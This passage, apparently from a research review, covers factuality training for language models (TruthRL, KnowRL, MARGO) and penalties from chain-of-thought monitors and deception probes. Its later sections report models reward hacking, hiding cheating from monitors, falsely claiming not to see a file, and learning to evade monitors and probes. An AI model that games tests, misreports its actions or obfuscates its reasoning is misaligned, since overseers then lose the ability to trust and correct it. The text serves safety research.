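| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

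This experiment comes close to the one that Yu and colleagues' survey lists as missing, and it strongly supports the explanation that training rewards guessing. With the binary reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers increased by about 10 percentage points and its right answers by about 5. Changing only the reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%, a far larger effect than any trace penalty has produced on recalled facts.

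The model's abstentions were also fairly well targeted. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 38% before training to 60% afterwards, whereas abstaining at random would have left it unchanged. Both models lost a few right answers, about one percentage point for Llama and four for Qwen.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the model retrieved web pages. The figures are for Llama on CRAG.

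| Reward for abstaining | Guess pays if chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wrong answers fell steadily as abstaining became more rewarding, but right answers fell too. The reward also depends on checking the answers reliably. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a model to check the answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly.

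### KnowRL against TruthRL

Ren and colleagues compared KnowRL with TruthRL's reward, using the same training questions and GRPO settings. In their main test, they used one response per question and a temperature of zero, where temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. KnowRL gave fewer wrong answers than TruthRL in three of four comparisons. When they repeated the evaluation with five responses per question at a temperature of 0.6, KnowRL did better in all four. The second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, is a reasoning model that its developers trained with reinforcement learning. These are the results on SimpleQA.

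| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-7B | None | 4.80 | 59.47 | 35.73 | 7.48 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | TruthRL | 4.33 | 49.07 | 46.60 | 8.15 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | KnowRL | 3.20 | 40.20 | 56.60 | 7.32 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 3.20 | 62.47 | 34.33 | 4.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TruthRL | 3.20 | 50.73 | 46.07 | 5.93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | KnowRL | 2.80 | 48.27 | 48.93 | 5.50 |

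On ChineseSimpleQA, KnowRL gave 28.40% wrong answers with Skywork and 28.07% with the distilled model, compared with 32.60% and 30.47% for TruthRL.

This is the best evidence for KnowRL, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the trace reward, because the two methods also reward abstaining differently. Under TruthRL, a guess is worthwhile if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. KnowRL's answer reward raises that threshold to 67%. Based on Wei and colleagues' results, the higher threshold alone should produce more abstentions and fewer wrong answers, the same differences seen here between KnowRL and TruthRL. A fair test would run the same repeated evaluation on the version of KnowRL with no trace reward.

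The last column fits poorly with the claim that KnowRL teaches a model what it knows. A model that learned this would answer the questions it knew and decline the rest, so a larger share of its answers would be right. That share went from 7.48% to 7.32% for Skywork and from 4.89% to 5.50% for the distilled model. TruthRL's reward did only slightly better. The percentages rest on a handful of right answers, because these models know so few of the answers on SimpleQA, but they look more like a general increase in caution than better knowledge of the models' own limits. A larger distilled model with 14 billion parameters gave a somewhat better result. Under KnowRL, its right answers on SimpleQA rose from 11 to 16 out of 300, while wrong answers fell by about 15 percentage points.

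The repeated evaluation also makes the ablation look fragile. KnowRL's distilled model answered 58.33% of the Chinese questions wrongly at temperature zero and 28.07% at temperature 0.6. That 30-point gap, from a change in sampling temperature alone, is larger than the 17-point gap between having and not having a trace reward.

### Adding a reasoning reward to TruthRL

Wei and colleagues also tested whether grading the trace helps, although in this test the model had retrieved web pages to read. They first had the reasoning in the untrained Llama's responses graded, and the scores averaged 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong answers and 0% for abstentions. Because of this strong correlation, they tried rewarding good reasoning, combining the outcome reward $r$ with a reasoning reward $q$ in three ways.

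| Reward | Right answers | Wrong answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ only | 56.6 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| $r(1+q)$ | 56.4 | 19.4 | 54.7 |
| $r + \lambda q$ | 55.2 | 19.1 | 59.1 |
| $rq$ if the answer is right, otherwise $r$ | 54.9 | 19.3 | 55.1 |

None of the three noticeably changed the share of wrong answers. Only the additive reward improved the reasoning score, by 2.5 points, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The correlation between good reasoning and right answers had suggested a much larger benefit.

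The first formula has a flaw that may explain its poor result. For a wrong answer, $r$ is −1, so good reasoning makes the reward more negative. A response with a reasoning score of 1 would lose 2 points, while one with a score of 0 would lose 1. The additive formula avoids this, but it favours guessing if abstentions still get reasoning scores near zero. Because the reasoning reward measured general quality, a penalty specifically for false claims might do better. Wei and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward already improves reasoning somewhat, and that improving it further requires more careful design.

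### Long answers, where silence earns nothing

A reward for abstaining suits questions with a single short answer. A biography contains many facts, and a model can get some right and invent others. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long answers of this kind, using a reward that graded only the answer, not the reasoning.

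They first fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning responses, choosing those with the highest share of supported claims in the answer. They then used GRPO with a program that extracts the claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. If the answer has $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and overall quality count. An answer that makes no claims gets zero from the first two terms, so "I don't know" earns less than almost anything else.

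In the main version, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the average share of supported claims over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. The number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, and the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time.

Abstention can't explain these gains, since the answers contained more true claims than before. But the model may have learned to leave out the claims it was least sure of and add others that were easier to get right. Versions without the judge's preference did this to excess. In one, with $\lambda = 0.01$, 74.5% of claims were supported, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model only 36.9% of the time. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct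 facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues did not check whether the claims in the traces became more accurate. They report that the traces grew longer early in training, then levelled off, and used strategies such as synthesis, summary and comparison. The experiment shows that a model can fabricate much less without any penalty on its trace, although some of the improvement came from fine-tuning on selected responses, which alone raised the supported share to 55.9%. All of these results come from automatic judges, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of human checks as a limitation.

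### Comparing answers with and without a trace

An answer-only reward can also discourage harmful reasoning if training includes answers that the model gives without reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARGO, a method that does this with Qwen3 models, which can respond with or without a trace.

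The researchers first compared answers with and without thinking on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected the answer on 11.74% of the questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 7.50%. In one example, a model correctly answers without a trace that Australia administers Christmas Island. When it reasons first, it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom. Some of these reversals would probably also occur between two attempts in the same mode, because the model samples its words at random. But the comparison somewhat supports the idea that false claims in a trace can produce a wrong answer, even when the model could have given the right one.

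MARGO puts six responses with a trace and two without into the same GRPO group. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, with a tiny bonus for format. Suppose two of the six responses with a trace are right, and both direct answers are right. The four wrong responses would have an advantage of −0.71 in a group of only the six responses with a trace, but they have −1 in the mixed group. The difference is larger when all six responses with a trace are wrong. Each would have an advantage of zero in a group without the direct answers, but has −0.58 when both direct answers are included and right. Training therefore makes traces that lead to wrong answers less likely without checking the claims in them.

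| Training | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy | Qwen3-8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, answering with a trace | 22.81 | 27.59 |
| GRPO, all responses with a trace | 23.31 | 27.92 |
| MARGO | 25.49 | 29.57 |

The averages cover six sets of factual questions. With the same questions and the same kind of reward, MARGO beat ordinary GRPO by about 2 points on both models. Since abstaining counts as wrong in both training and these scores, the gain must come from more correct answers. Wang and colleagues also found that MARGO reduced the share of correct direct answers that thinking overturned, while ordinary GRPO hardly changed it.

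The gain depended on the choice of training questions. The researchers had selected questions on which one mode did much better than the other. When they trained Qwen3-4B on randomly chosen questions instead, its average accuracy was 22.85%, almost exactly that of the untrained model. On many factual questions, the trace probably neither helps nor hurts much, so training the model to avoid bad traces on them does little to improve accuracy.

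### Changing only the credit for each step

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than KnowRL to changing only the treatment of the trace. Its method, SSC-GRPO, uses the same answer reward and data as its GRPO baseline and changes only how strongly the update applies to each step. It needs no outside source of facts.

The model being trained compares each step of a response with the other seven responses to the same question. It scores the step 1 if another response supports it, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise, with responses that reached the right answer counting four times as much as the rest. SSC-GRPO then multiplies the step's advantage by

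$$w = 1 \pm 0.05\,z$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the step's consistency exceeds the average for its response. The sign is plus when the response has a positive advantage and minus when it has a negative one, and $w$ must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. This is a very gentle penalty. In a response with the right answer, a step two standard deviations below average still gets 90% of the usual reinforcement, whereas FSPO would turn a contradicted sentence's advantage negative. When the researchers raised 0.05 to 0.2, accuracy fell on all four mathematics benchmarks.

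| Model | Training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 51.08 | 19.58 | 9.72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | SSC-GRPO | 52.42 | 21.17 | 10.58 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GRPO | 69.80 | 54.46 | 17.80 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SSC-GRPO | 71.12 | 55.32 | 19.46 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 69.80 | 40.27 | 23.78 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | SSC-GRPO | 71.36 | 42.84 | 24.34 |

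SSC-GRPO improved all nine scores, by between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Each gain is small enough to doubt on its own, but because the gains appear across three models, the effect is fairly likely to be real. The researchers also retrained FSPO in the same setting, with less consistent results. It beat GRPO in six of the nine comparisons but scored 5.4 points lower on TruthfulQA with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers report no abstention rates, so some of SSC-GRPO's gain on TruthfulQA could come from saying less.

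The method relies on the model already knowing the fact. To find out how often it does, the researchers had a larger model locate the false step behind each wrong answer from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and turn it into a separate question. The smaller model answered about two-thirds of these questions correctly, which suggests that the surrounding reasoning had caused those errors. Errors of this kind fell from 22.76% of all responses before training to 16.90% after SSC-GRPO. The researchers have no matching figure for GRPO, which might have reduced these errors too. The questions also came from a set used for mathematical training, where missing knowledge is rare. Missing knowledge is probably the main cause of error on SimpleQA, where a 7-billion-parameter model gets only a few percent of the answers right.

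The consistency check would also fail when the model lacks the right knowledge. If a model has learned that Rome lies at 47 degrees north, most of its responses will give 47, and the check will flag the one that gives the correct 42. Giving extra weight to responses with right final answers wouldn't help in the comparison with New York, because 47 leads to the right answer too.

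## Penalties from a monitor that reads the trace or the answer

In most of the experiments so far, a model that stopped writing false claims might have corrected them or only left them out. Experiments on cheating make these two outcomes easier to tell apart, because a program can check whether the model cheated, regardless of what the model wrote in its trace. Researchers can penalize the model when a monitor detects signs of cheating, then compare how often the monitor flags cheating with how often the model cheats.

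### Cheating on coding tests

The best-known experiment of this kind is in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., March 2025), the source of the earlier example of a cheating trace. The experiment used a reasoning model comparable to o3-mini and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. During training, the model discovered two tricks that worked on many tasks. One made the program quit before the tests could fail it, and the other skipped the tests.

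Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. It caught 95% of these hacks when it read both traces and actions, but only 60% when it read the actions alone. The traces helped because the monitored model often wrote in them that it was going to get around the tests.

The researchers then added a trace penalty, which lowered the reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in the trace. At first, the penalized model cheated less and solved more tasks properly than a model without the penalty. With further training, however, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in the trace. It still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now missed most of the cheating.

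A small example explains both phases. It uses GRPO for illustration, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a penalty of 1 for admitting to cheating. In the last column, the task is so hard that no response in the group solves it honestly.

| Response | Advantage, tests only | Advantage with trace penalty | Advantage with trace penalty, no honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | +0.58 | +1 | not in the group |
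| Cheats and admits it | +0.58 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Cheats without admitting it | +0.58 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Tries honestly and fails | −1.73 | −1 | −0.71 |

Early in training, silent cheating is rare, so most groups don't include it and the penalty reinforces only honest solutions. Silent cheating gets as much reward as an honest solution, and an honest failure gets no more than an admitted cheat. Once silent cheating appears, it is the only response that training reinforces on hard tasks.

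The training monitor read the trace but not the code edits or other actions, because Baker and colleagues wanted to study pressure on the trace in isolation. In an objection included in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Josh Levy argues that this made hiding the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also seen the actions, he argues, the model would have had to disguise the cheating itself, and solving the problem might have been easier.

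An Anthropic experiment described in the same essay only partly supports him. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant security flaws in code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to get past a monitor that read only the code and one that read both the trace and the code, but it failed to improve when it faced both monitors at once. In that setting, showing a monitor the actions was not enough, but using two monitors with different weaknesses was.

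Both models in the OpenAI experiment are now several generations old. Other researchers have since reproduced the hiding in small open models, while the evidence from production models comes mostly from traces that developers graded by accident. More recent work has also found that traces can omit cheating for reasons other than a trace penalty, which complicates the explanation.

### Silent traces without a trace penalty

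Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models to cheat without penalizing anything in their traces. They used two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. In each experiment, one copy earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other earned reward for something else:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it.
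- The prompt asked for preference scores for two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini.
- The prompt asked for working code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

The copies with the wrong reward cheated in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read the prompt and the trace flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. On the word-limit task, the traces were mostly about staying within the limit, but the outputs could be three times too long. Some coding traces shrank to a few words.

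Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what the prompt tells them and still learn to produce whatever earns reward. When they removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt no longer directly contradicted the reward, the monitor still did about as badly on average, although it did better with one of the three models.

A trace that doesn't mention a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a penalty caused the model to hide it. Stronger evidence requires a comparison with a model that learned the same behaviour without the penalty. Baker and colleagues had such a model, and its traces still revealed the cheating, so their conclusion holds. A study that reports only low detection rates after training against a monitor doesn't show that the penalty caused the model to hide anything.

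Yan and Hewitt also made the traces more open. They had another model infer from past responses what the reward favoured, then included this description in the prompt for half of the responses in a new training run. They removed the description from the prompt when training the model on these responses, so that it would learn to mention the real objective without being told it. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The cheating rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model on the word-limit task.

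*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result on repairing faulty code. The models hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. Training that encouraged traces to reflect the model's real method exposed this shortcut but did not eliminate it. The models passed nearly all the visible tests, while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%.

So a penalty can remove an admission of cheating from the trace without stopping the cheating, and other training can restore the admission while the cheating continues. This counts somewhat against the causal hypothesis, which requires changes in the trace to change the answer. But admitting to a shortcut is different from correcting a premise, and a corrected premise might affect the answer more.

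### KL penalties and the cost of an unusual trace

A KL penalty can also make the trace stop matching the behaviour, even though it doesn't measure truth or cheating. Researchers found this in a preliminary investigation in June 2026, when they trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve honestly less than 2% of the time. The prompt described several ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them, but cheating still earned the reward.

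The models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32B, the traces matched the behaviour less often when training included the KL penalty. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the mismatch was already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it.

Mroueh's formula for the best policy under GRPO suggests how this happens, though the researchers used a related algorithm. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio that they had in the reference copy. Suppose the reference copy announces that it will cheat in 0.1% of its traces, and then does so 90% of the time. After an ordinary trace, it cheats 1% of the time. Silent cheating is then about 11 times as common as announced cheating:

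$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.01}{0.001 \times 0.90} \approx 11$$

If training makes cheating common and both kinds of cheating earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 11 to 1. The KL penalty in effect lowers the model's reward for writing an unusual trace, and a model that can cheat without reasoning about it avoids that reduction. Without the KL penalty, training could come to favour traces that announce the cheat, because the model cheats more reliably after announcing it.

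Two changes support this account. Applying the KL penalty only to the output roughly halved the mismatch between trace and behaviour. Penalizing the mismatch by 0.5 points, compared with a reward of 4 for a successful hack, made the trace match the behaviour, but the model still cheated. The investigation covered only a few fixed hacks and used a language model to judge whether a trace described the cheating.

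On factual questions, a KL penalty could keep a false claim in the trace after the claim has stopped influencing the answer. A model might learn to answer correctly but still write that Rome lies at 47 degrees, because the KL penalty holds its trace close to the old wording. A trace penalty would then remove the false claim without improving the answer.

### Penalizing only the final output

Penalizing only the final output, which might seem to avoid hidden reasoning, can still change the trace. In July 2025, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues showed this in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. They trained Qwen3-4B on small puzzles, with a reward for the right answer and a penalty that never depended on the trace.

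In the first puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. Training penalized the word "detector" in the model's final explanation. The word also became less common in the trace, and in some runs it disappeared.

The second experiment gave the model access to a computer terminal and a file that checked its answers. The researchers had altered the target answer so that an honest solution could never pass. To earn the reward, the model had to change the file or read the stored answer, which was labeled "ground truth". When the researchers penalized that phrase in the output, it almost vanished from the trace too. The model did just as well on the task because it still read the stored answer.

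Tomek Korbak points out in a comment on the note that penalizing a single phrase might make the phrase less likely everywhere. But when the researchers instead used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the output discussed reading the file, the model still discussed it less in both the output and the trace. Its average success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

In most responses from these penalized runs, the model read the file but claimed in the same turn that it could not see it. The runs without the penalty contained no such claims. This is the note's most worrying result about fabrication, because penalizing a true admission led the model to put a false statement in its answer.

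lukemarks and colleagues suggest two ways in which the penalty reaches the trace. The same network writes both parts, so a change in how it writes outputs may also change how it writes traces. The output also depends on the trace that precedes it, so training may favour traces that lead to acceptable outputs.

The second route works even if the trace and the output share no writing habits. Suppose a model mentions the stored answer in half of its traces. The output mentions it 80% of the time after those traces, but only 20% of the time after the others. If the model loses one point for each mention in the output, traces that omit the answer earn 0.6 points more on average. Training then makes such traces more likely, even though nothing grades the traces themselves.

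Penalizing fabricated answers also puts indirect pressure on the traces, so a model trained this way doesn't show what happens to traces without a penalty. If an experiment compared it with a model penalized for false claims in its traces, and both ended with fewer such claims, the trace penalty would look weaker than it was. The answer-penalized model might also still rely on a false belief that it had stopped stating.

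Wen and colleagues showed that an ordinary outcome reward also affects traces, so every arm of the experiment changes them. A penalty for mentioning something in the answer gives the model a reason to drop the subject from its trace, whether or not the model stops using the information, whereas a penalty for wrong answers gives it a reason to stop using a false belief that leads to errors. The best baseline is a model with the same outcome reward and no extra penalty.

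lukemarks and colleagues also tried using one model for the trace and another for the output, which removes the shared network. In the experiment with the stored answer, the penalized phrase became more common in the trace in 5 of 10 runs. This separation is only a partial fix, since the model that writes the trace still earns a reward that depends on the output.

In a comment on the note, Rohin Shah gave several reasons for caution: the cheating was easy and probably needed little reasoning, the experiment used a single task, and only cheating could earn the task reward. He also noted that the judge's average penalty for the trace fell only from about 0.32 to 0.13, while performance on the task dropped. One of the researchers replied that in a run four times as long, the trace penalty fell to 0.05 with a success rate of 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs. That is only one run,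 but it suggests the loss in performance may be temporary.

### Whether hiding carries over to new tasks

A model that learns to hide one kind of cheating might hide only that kind. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that came with extra information. The prompt told the model to ignore this information, but the reward went to the answer it favoured. There were four kinds of task:

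- questions with leaked but incorrect scores from a grader;
- factual questions in which the user had already stated a belief;
- a choice between two functions, where the faulty one passed a leaked set of tests;
- moral choices in which the corrupt option benefited the user.

In each run, the researchers trained the model on three of the four tasks and tested it on the fourth. They added 800 ordinary questions to training to limit side effects. A monitor penalized any mention of using the extra information, either in the trace or in a summary the model wrote afterward. The final test also included medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief, a task that never appeared in training.

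When the trace was penalized, the models took the rewarded shortcut almost every time on the training tasks, while the monitor flagged almost none of the traces. The same pattern appeared on the fourth task and the medical questions. It also appeared when only the summary was penalized, which extends the finding of lukemarks and colleagues to tasks outside training.

As a control, the researchers removed the special formatting that set the extra information apart, in case the models had only learned a rule about that formatting. The hiding still carried over to untrained tasks, but less strongly. With Qwen3-8B and a penalty on the trace, it carried over when the untrained task involved code or leaked scores, but not when it involved questions with a user's belief. The run that left out the moral choices went wrong.

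These results show that hiding can spread, but they don't establish how often it would. The researchers ran the experiment with four random seeds, and the published curves show the clearest examples. The tasks were artificial, and the models could find the rewarded option without reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest that some of the silence on new tasks could have appeared without a penalty.

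If the same thing happens with false factual claims, a penalized model's traces on new subjects won't be enough to reveal it. A model that has learned to leave out doubtful latitudes might also leave out doubtful drug doses, so its traces would look cleaner on medical questions too. Its answers would still show whether it had corrected its beliefs or only left out the doubtful claims, because corrected beliefs should also lead to fewer wrong answers.

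### When a false claim earns reward

These experiments penalized admissions, which are usually true. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) include a case closer to fabrication in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B without a reasoning trace, so their monitors read only the answer. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

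The experiments began with coding problems that the model could pass by overwriting the tests. A larger language model acted as the monitor, and each flagged response lost as much reward as passing the tests earned. Most runs still ended in cheating. In three of the runs, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other monitors that the model had never faced fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. A separate judge is still a better choice for the final evaluation, but it may share the weaknesses that the model has learned to exploit.

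A simulated monitor with random mistakes worked better than a real one of similar accuracy, because the model could not learn a pattern in the mistakes. Wong and colleagues explain part of the result with the expected rewards. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and the model can solve 35% of the problems, the expected rewards are

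$$\text{cheating: } 3 + 0.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

By the same arithmetic, cheating becomes the better choice for the model if the monitor's detection rate falls below 75%. A real monitor can start above that level and drop below it as the model learns which cheating the monitor misses.

The model also has to be able to succeed honestly. On the hardest set of problems, of which the untrained model solved about 20%, every run without a monitor ended in cheating. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, 60% of those runs did. For factual questions, this suggests that penalties should work better on facts the model can already recall at least some of the time.

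In their biography task, the model wrote a paragraph about a historical figure and earned reward for the number of facts, the share that were true, and the overall quality. It learned to add many claims at the expense of accuracy, because false claims themselves earned reward by adding detail, and this gain outweighed the reward lost to errors.

A simple monitor did not reduce this kind of hallucination. Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, lowered its threshold for flagging responses, and replaced some of the hard examples with easier ones. Hallucination was 86.2% lower than in training without a monitor, a result they describe as full suppression. The better judge and the lower threshold mattered most. A penalty can therefore stop a model from fabricating claims even when fabrication is otherwise rewarded, if the judge keeps recognizing them. Since these models wrote no traces,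 the experiment doesn't show whether penalizing the trace would have the same effect.

Developers can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to choose among finished models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others. Half of the models that pass will then be well behaved. If developers instead train against the test and models can easily get around it, nearly every model will pass, and only about 10% of those will be well behaved. The same reasoning favours using a verifier of trace claims to compare training runs rather than training against it, at least when the verifier is easy to fool.

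### Hidden cheating and hidden false beliefs

The main reason to doubt that hidden false beliefs resemble hidden cheating is still that a model can usually replace a false latitude without losing reward, whereas it loses reward if it stops cheating on a hard problem.

A framework from Google DeepMind, also discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, makes this difference more precise. It splits the reward into one part for the output and one for the trace, and predicts how training affects the trace's usefulness for monitoring. That usefulness should improve if the two parts are aligned, stay about the same if they are independent, and get worse if they conflict, which happens when a trace that scores well cannot describe the reasoning that earns the output reward. The researchers report training results that fit these predictions, and found conflicting rewards difficult to optimize.

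Penalties on false factual claims don't all belong in one of these categories. The table compares the expected outcome reward for holding a false belief without stating it with the reward for giving it up. It uses the 25% chance of a correct guess from the earlier example and the 35% success rate for honest attempts from the coding experiment.

| Situation | Keeps the false belief or the cheating, unstated | Gives it up | Relation between the rewards |
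|---|---|---|---|
| Is Rome north of Milan? The model can recall 42 degrees | 0 | 1 | Aligned |
| Is Rome north of New York? The model can recall 42 degrees | 1 | 1 | Independent |
| The model doesn't know a fact and guesses | 0.25 | 0 for abstaining | In conflict |
| The model can pass a coding test by cheating | 1 | 0.35 | In conflict |

When a false claim supports something that earns more than the honest alternative, the model has the same incentive to hide it as in the cheating experiments. This happens when the model guesses at facts it cannot recall, when the reward favours detail and the verifier misses invented details, or when the model gets credit for claiming to have run a test it never ran. In each case, the model can avoid the trace penalty and keep the reward by not stating the false premise in the trace.

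A tie, as in the New York question, is less dangerous but does not guarantee correction.

The comparison also looks closer because recall requires so little reasoning. Hu and colleagues note in their survey that models tend to reveal cheating in their traces when it takes several steps and a lot of exploration, but often leave it out when it is more direct. Using a remembered latitude is very direct, so a model could easily drop the figure from its trace and still use it. It would have more trouble omitting the intermediate results of a long calculation.

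The factuality experiments, however, contain many examples of models that met a reward without becoming more accurate, and most did so visibly. The small models in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* padded their traces with supported sentences that added nothing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a larger bonus for detail made 88% more factual claims than the original model, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 45.7% of the time.

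Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found similar behaviour when they reproduced five methods, including KnowRL and Chen and colleagues' reward for long answers. They trained all five on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none gave a significant overall improvement over the untrained model. With Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but unrelated to the request. That method received only a tenth of its original training, so the result is not a fair measure of what it can achieve.

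Amatya and colleagues also tested the KnowRL model that Ren and colleagues released. Its score on SimpleQA rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, slightly more than the original paper reported. Amatya and colleagues attribute the rise largely to abstentions, because the model declined most of the questions and the score excludes those. On requests for long answers, where abstaining makes little sense, their own KnowRL-trained model wrote long, imprecise responses.

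The padding, irrelevant facts and refusals are visible to anyone who reads the responses, unlike the hiding in the coding experiments. They do show that models can satisfy a factuality reward without correcting their beliefs. Omitting a false premise would be another way to do this, and it would be much harder to see.

The earlier test with a series of cities could reveal such an omission. If the penalized model passes that test and a copy trained with the same outcome reward but without the trace penalty fails it, the penalty has probably corrected the belief.

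## Penalties from detectors that read a model's internal activations

A verifier or monitor that reads only text cannot flag a false premise that the model relies on but doesn't write down. The premise may still affect the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes each token. A deception probe is a small classifier trained on activations to separate honest text from deceptive text. A penalty based on such a probe could, in principle, apply to falsehoods that the trace leaves out.

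### How a probe detects a falsehood

The simplest kind, a linear probe, reads the activations $h$ of one layer at one token and computes

$$d(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples so that $d$ is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) insert the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" after every response. The probe reads the activations at "Yes", which is true if the model has just written that the sky is blue and a lie if it has written that the sky is green.

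In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that probes can detect lies that the text does not reveal. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all of which showed in the text whether the model was lying. They then tested the probes on models that had a hidden goal and denied it. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other, so a monitor that reads only the denial can do no better than guess. With the reasoning removed, a probe that read several layers and tokens had an AUC of 99.5%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing gives 50%.

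Across eight such models, the probe's median AUC was 90.8%, while comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question gave 91.3%. The probe's lowest AUC was 63%, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, but this rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that, without the example, the model did not believe it had the goal, and they stress that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief.

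Among fabricated answers, deception probes are better suited to detecting invented actions, such as a test the model falsely claims to have run, than errors that come from missing knowledge. If a model has learned that Rome lies at 47 degrees north and writes 47, it is mistaken but not lying, so the probe should not react. If it has learned 42 but writes 47 because the wrong figure earns more reward, the probe should react.

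### The Obfuscation Atlas and its four outcomes

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether a penalty from a deception probe makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the probe. Their environment, MBPP-Honeypot, consists of short Python exercises. The prompt shows a test, and the model earns reward for passing it.

In one exercise, the task is to write a function that sums the cubes of the first $n$ odd numbers. The visible test checks that it returns 28 for $n = 2$, because 1 + 27 = 28. A correct function computes $n^2(2n^2-1)$, while a hardcoded one returns 28 whatever the input. Both pass the visible test and earn the same reward, but the hardcoded function fails other tests that the researchers held back.

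The training objective combines three parts:

$$\text{task reward} - \alpha \times \text{probe penalty} - \beta \times \text{KL penalty}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the probe penalty and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The probe reads the activations of the model being trained, which change during training. The researchers trained the probe on chat examples of deception, not on hardcoded programs, because they wanted to steer models away from unanticipated deception.

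Classifying a trained model takes two runs of the probe on the same response, one with the trained model's activations and one with the original model's.

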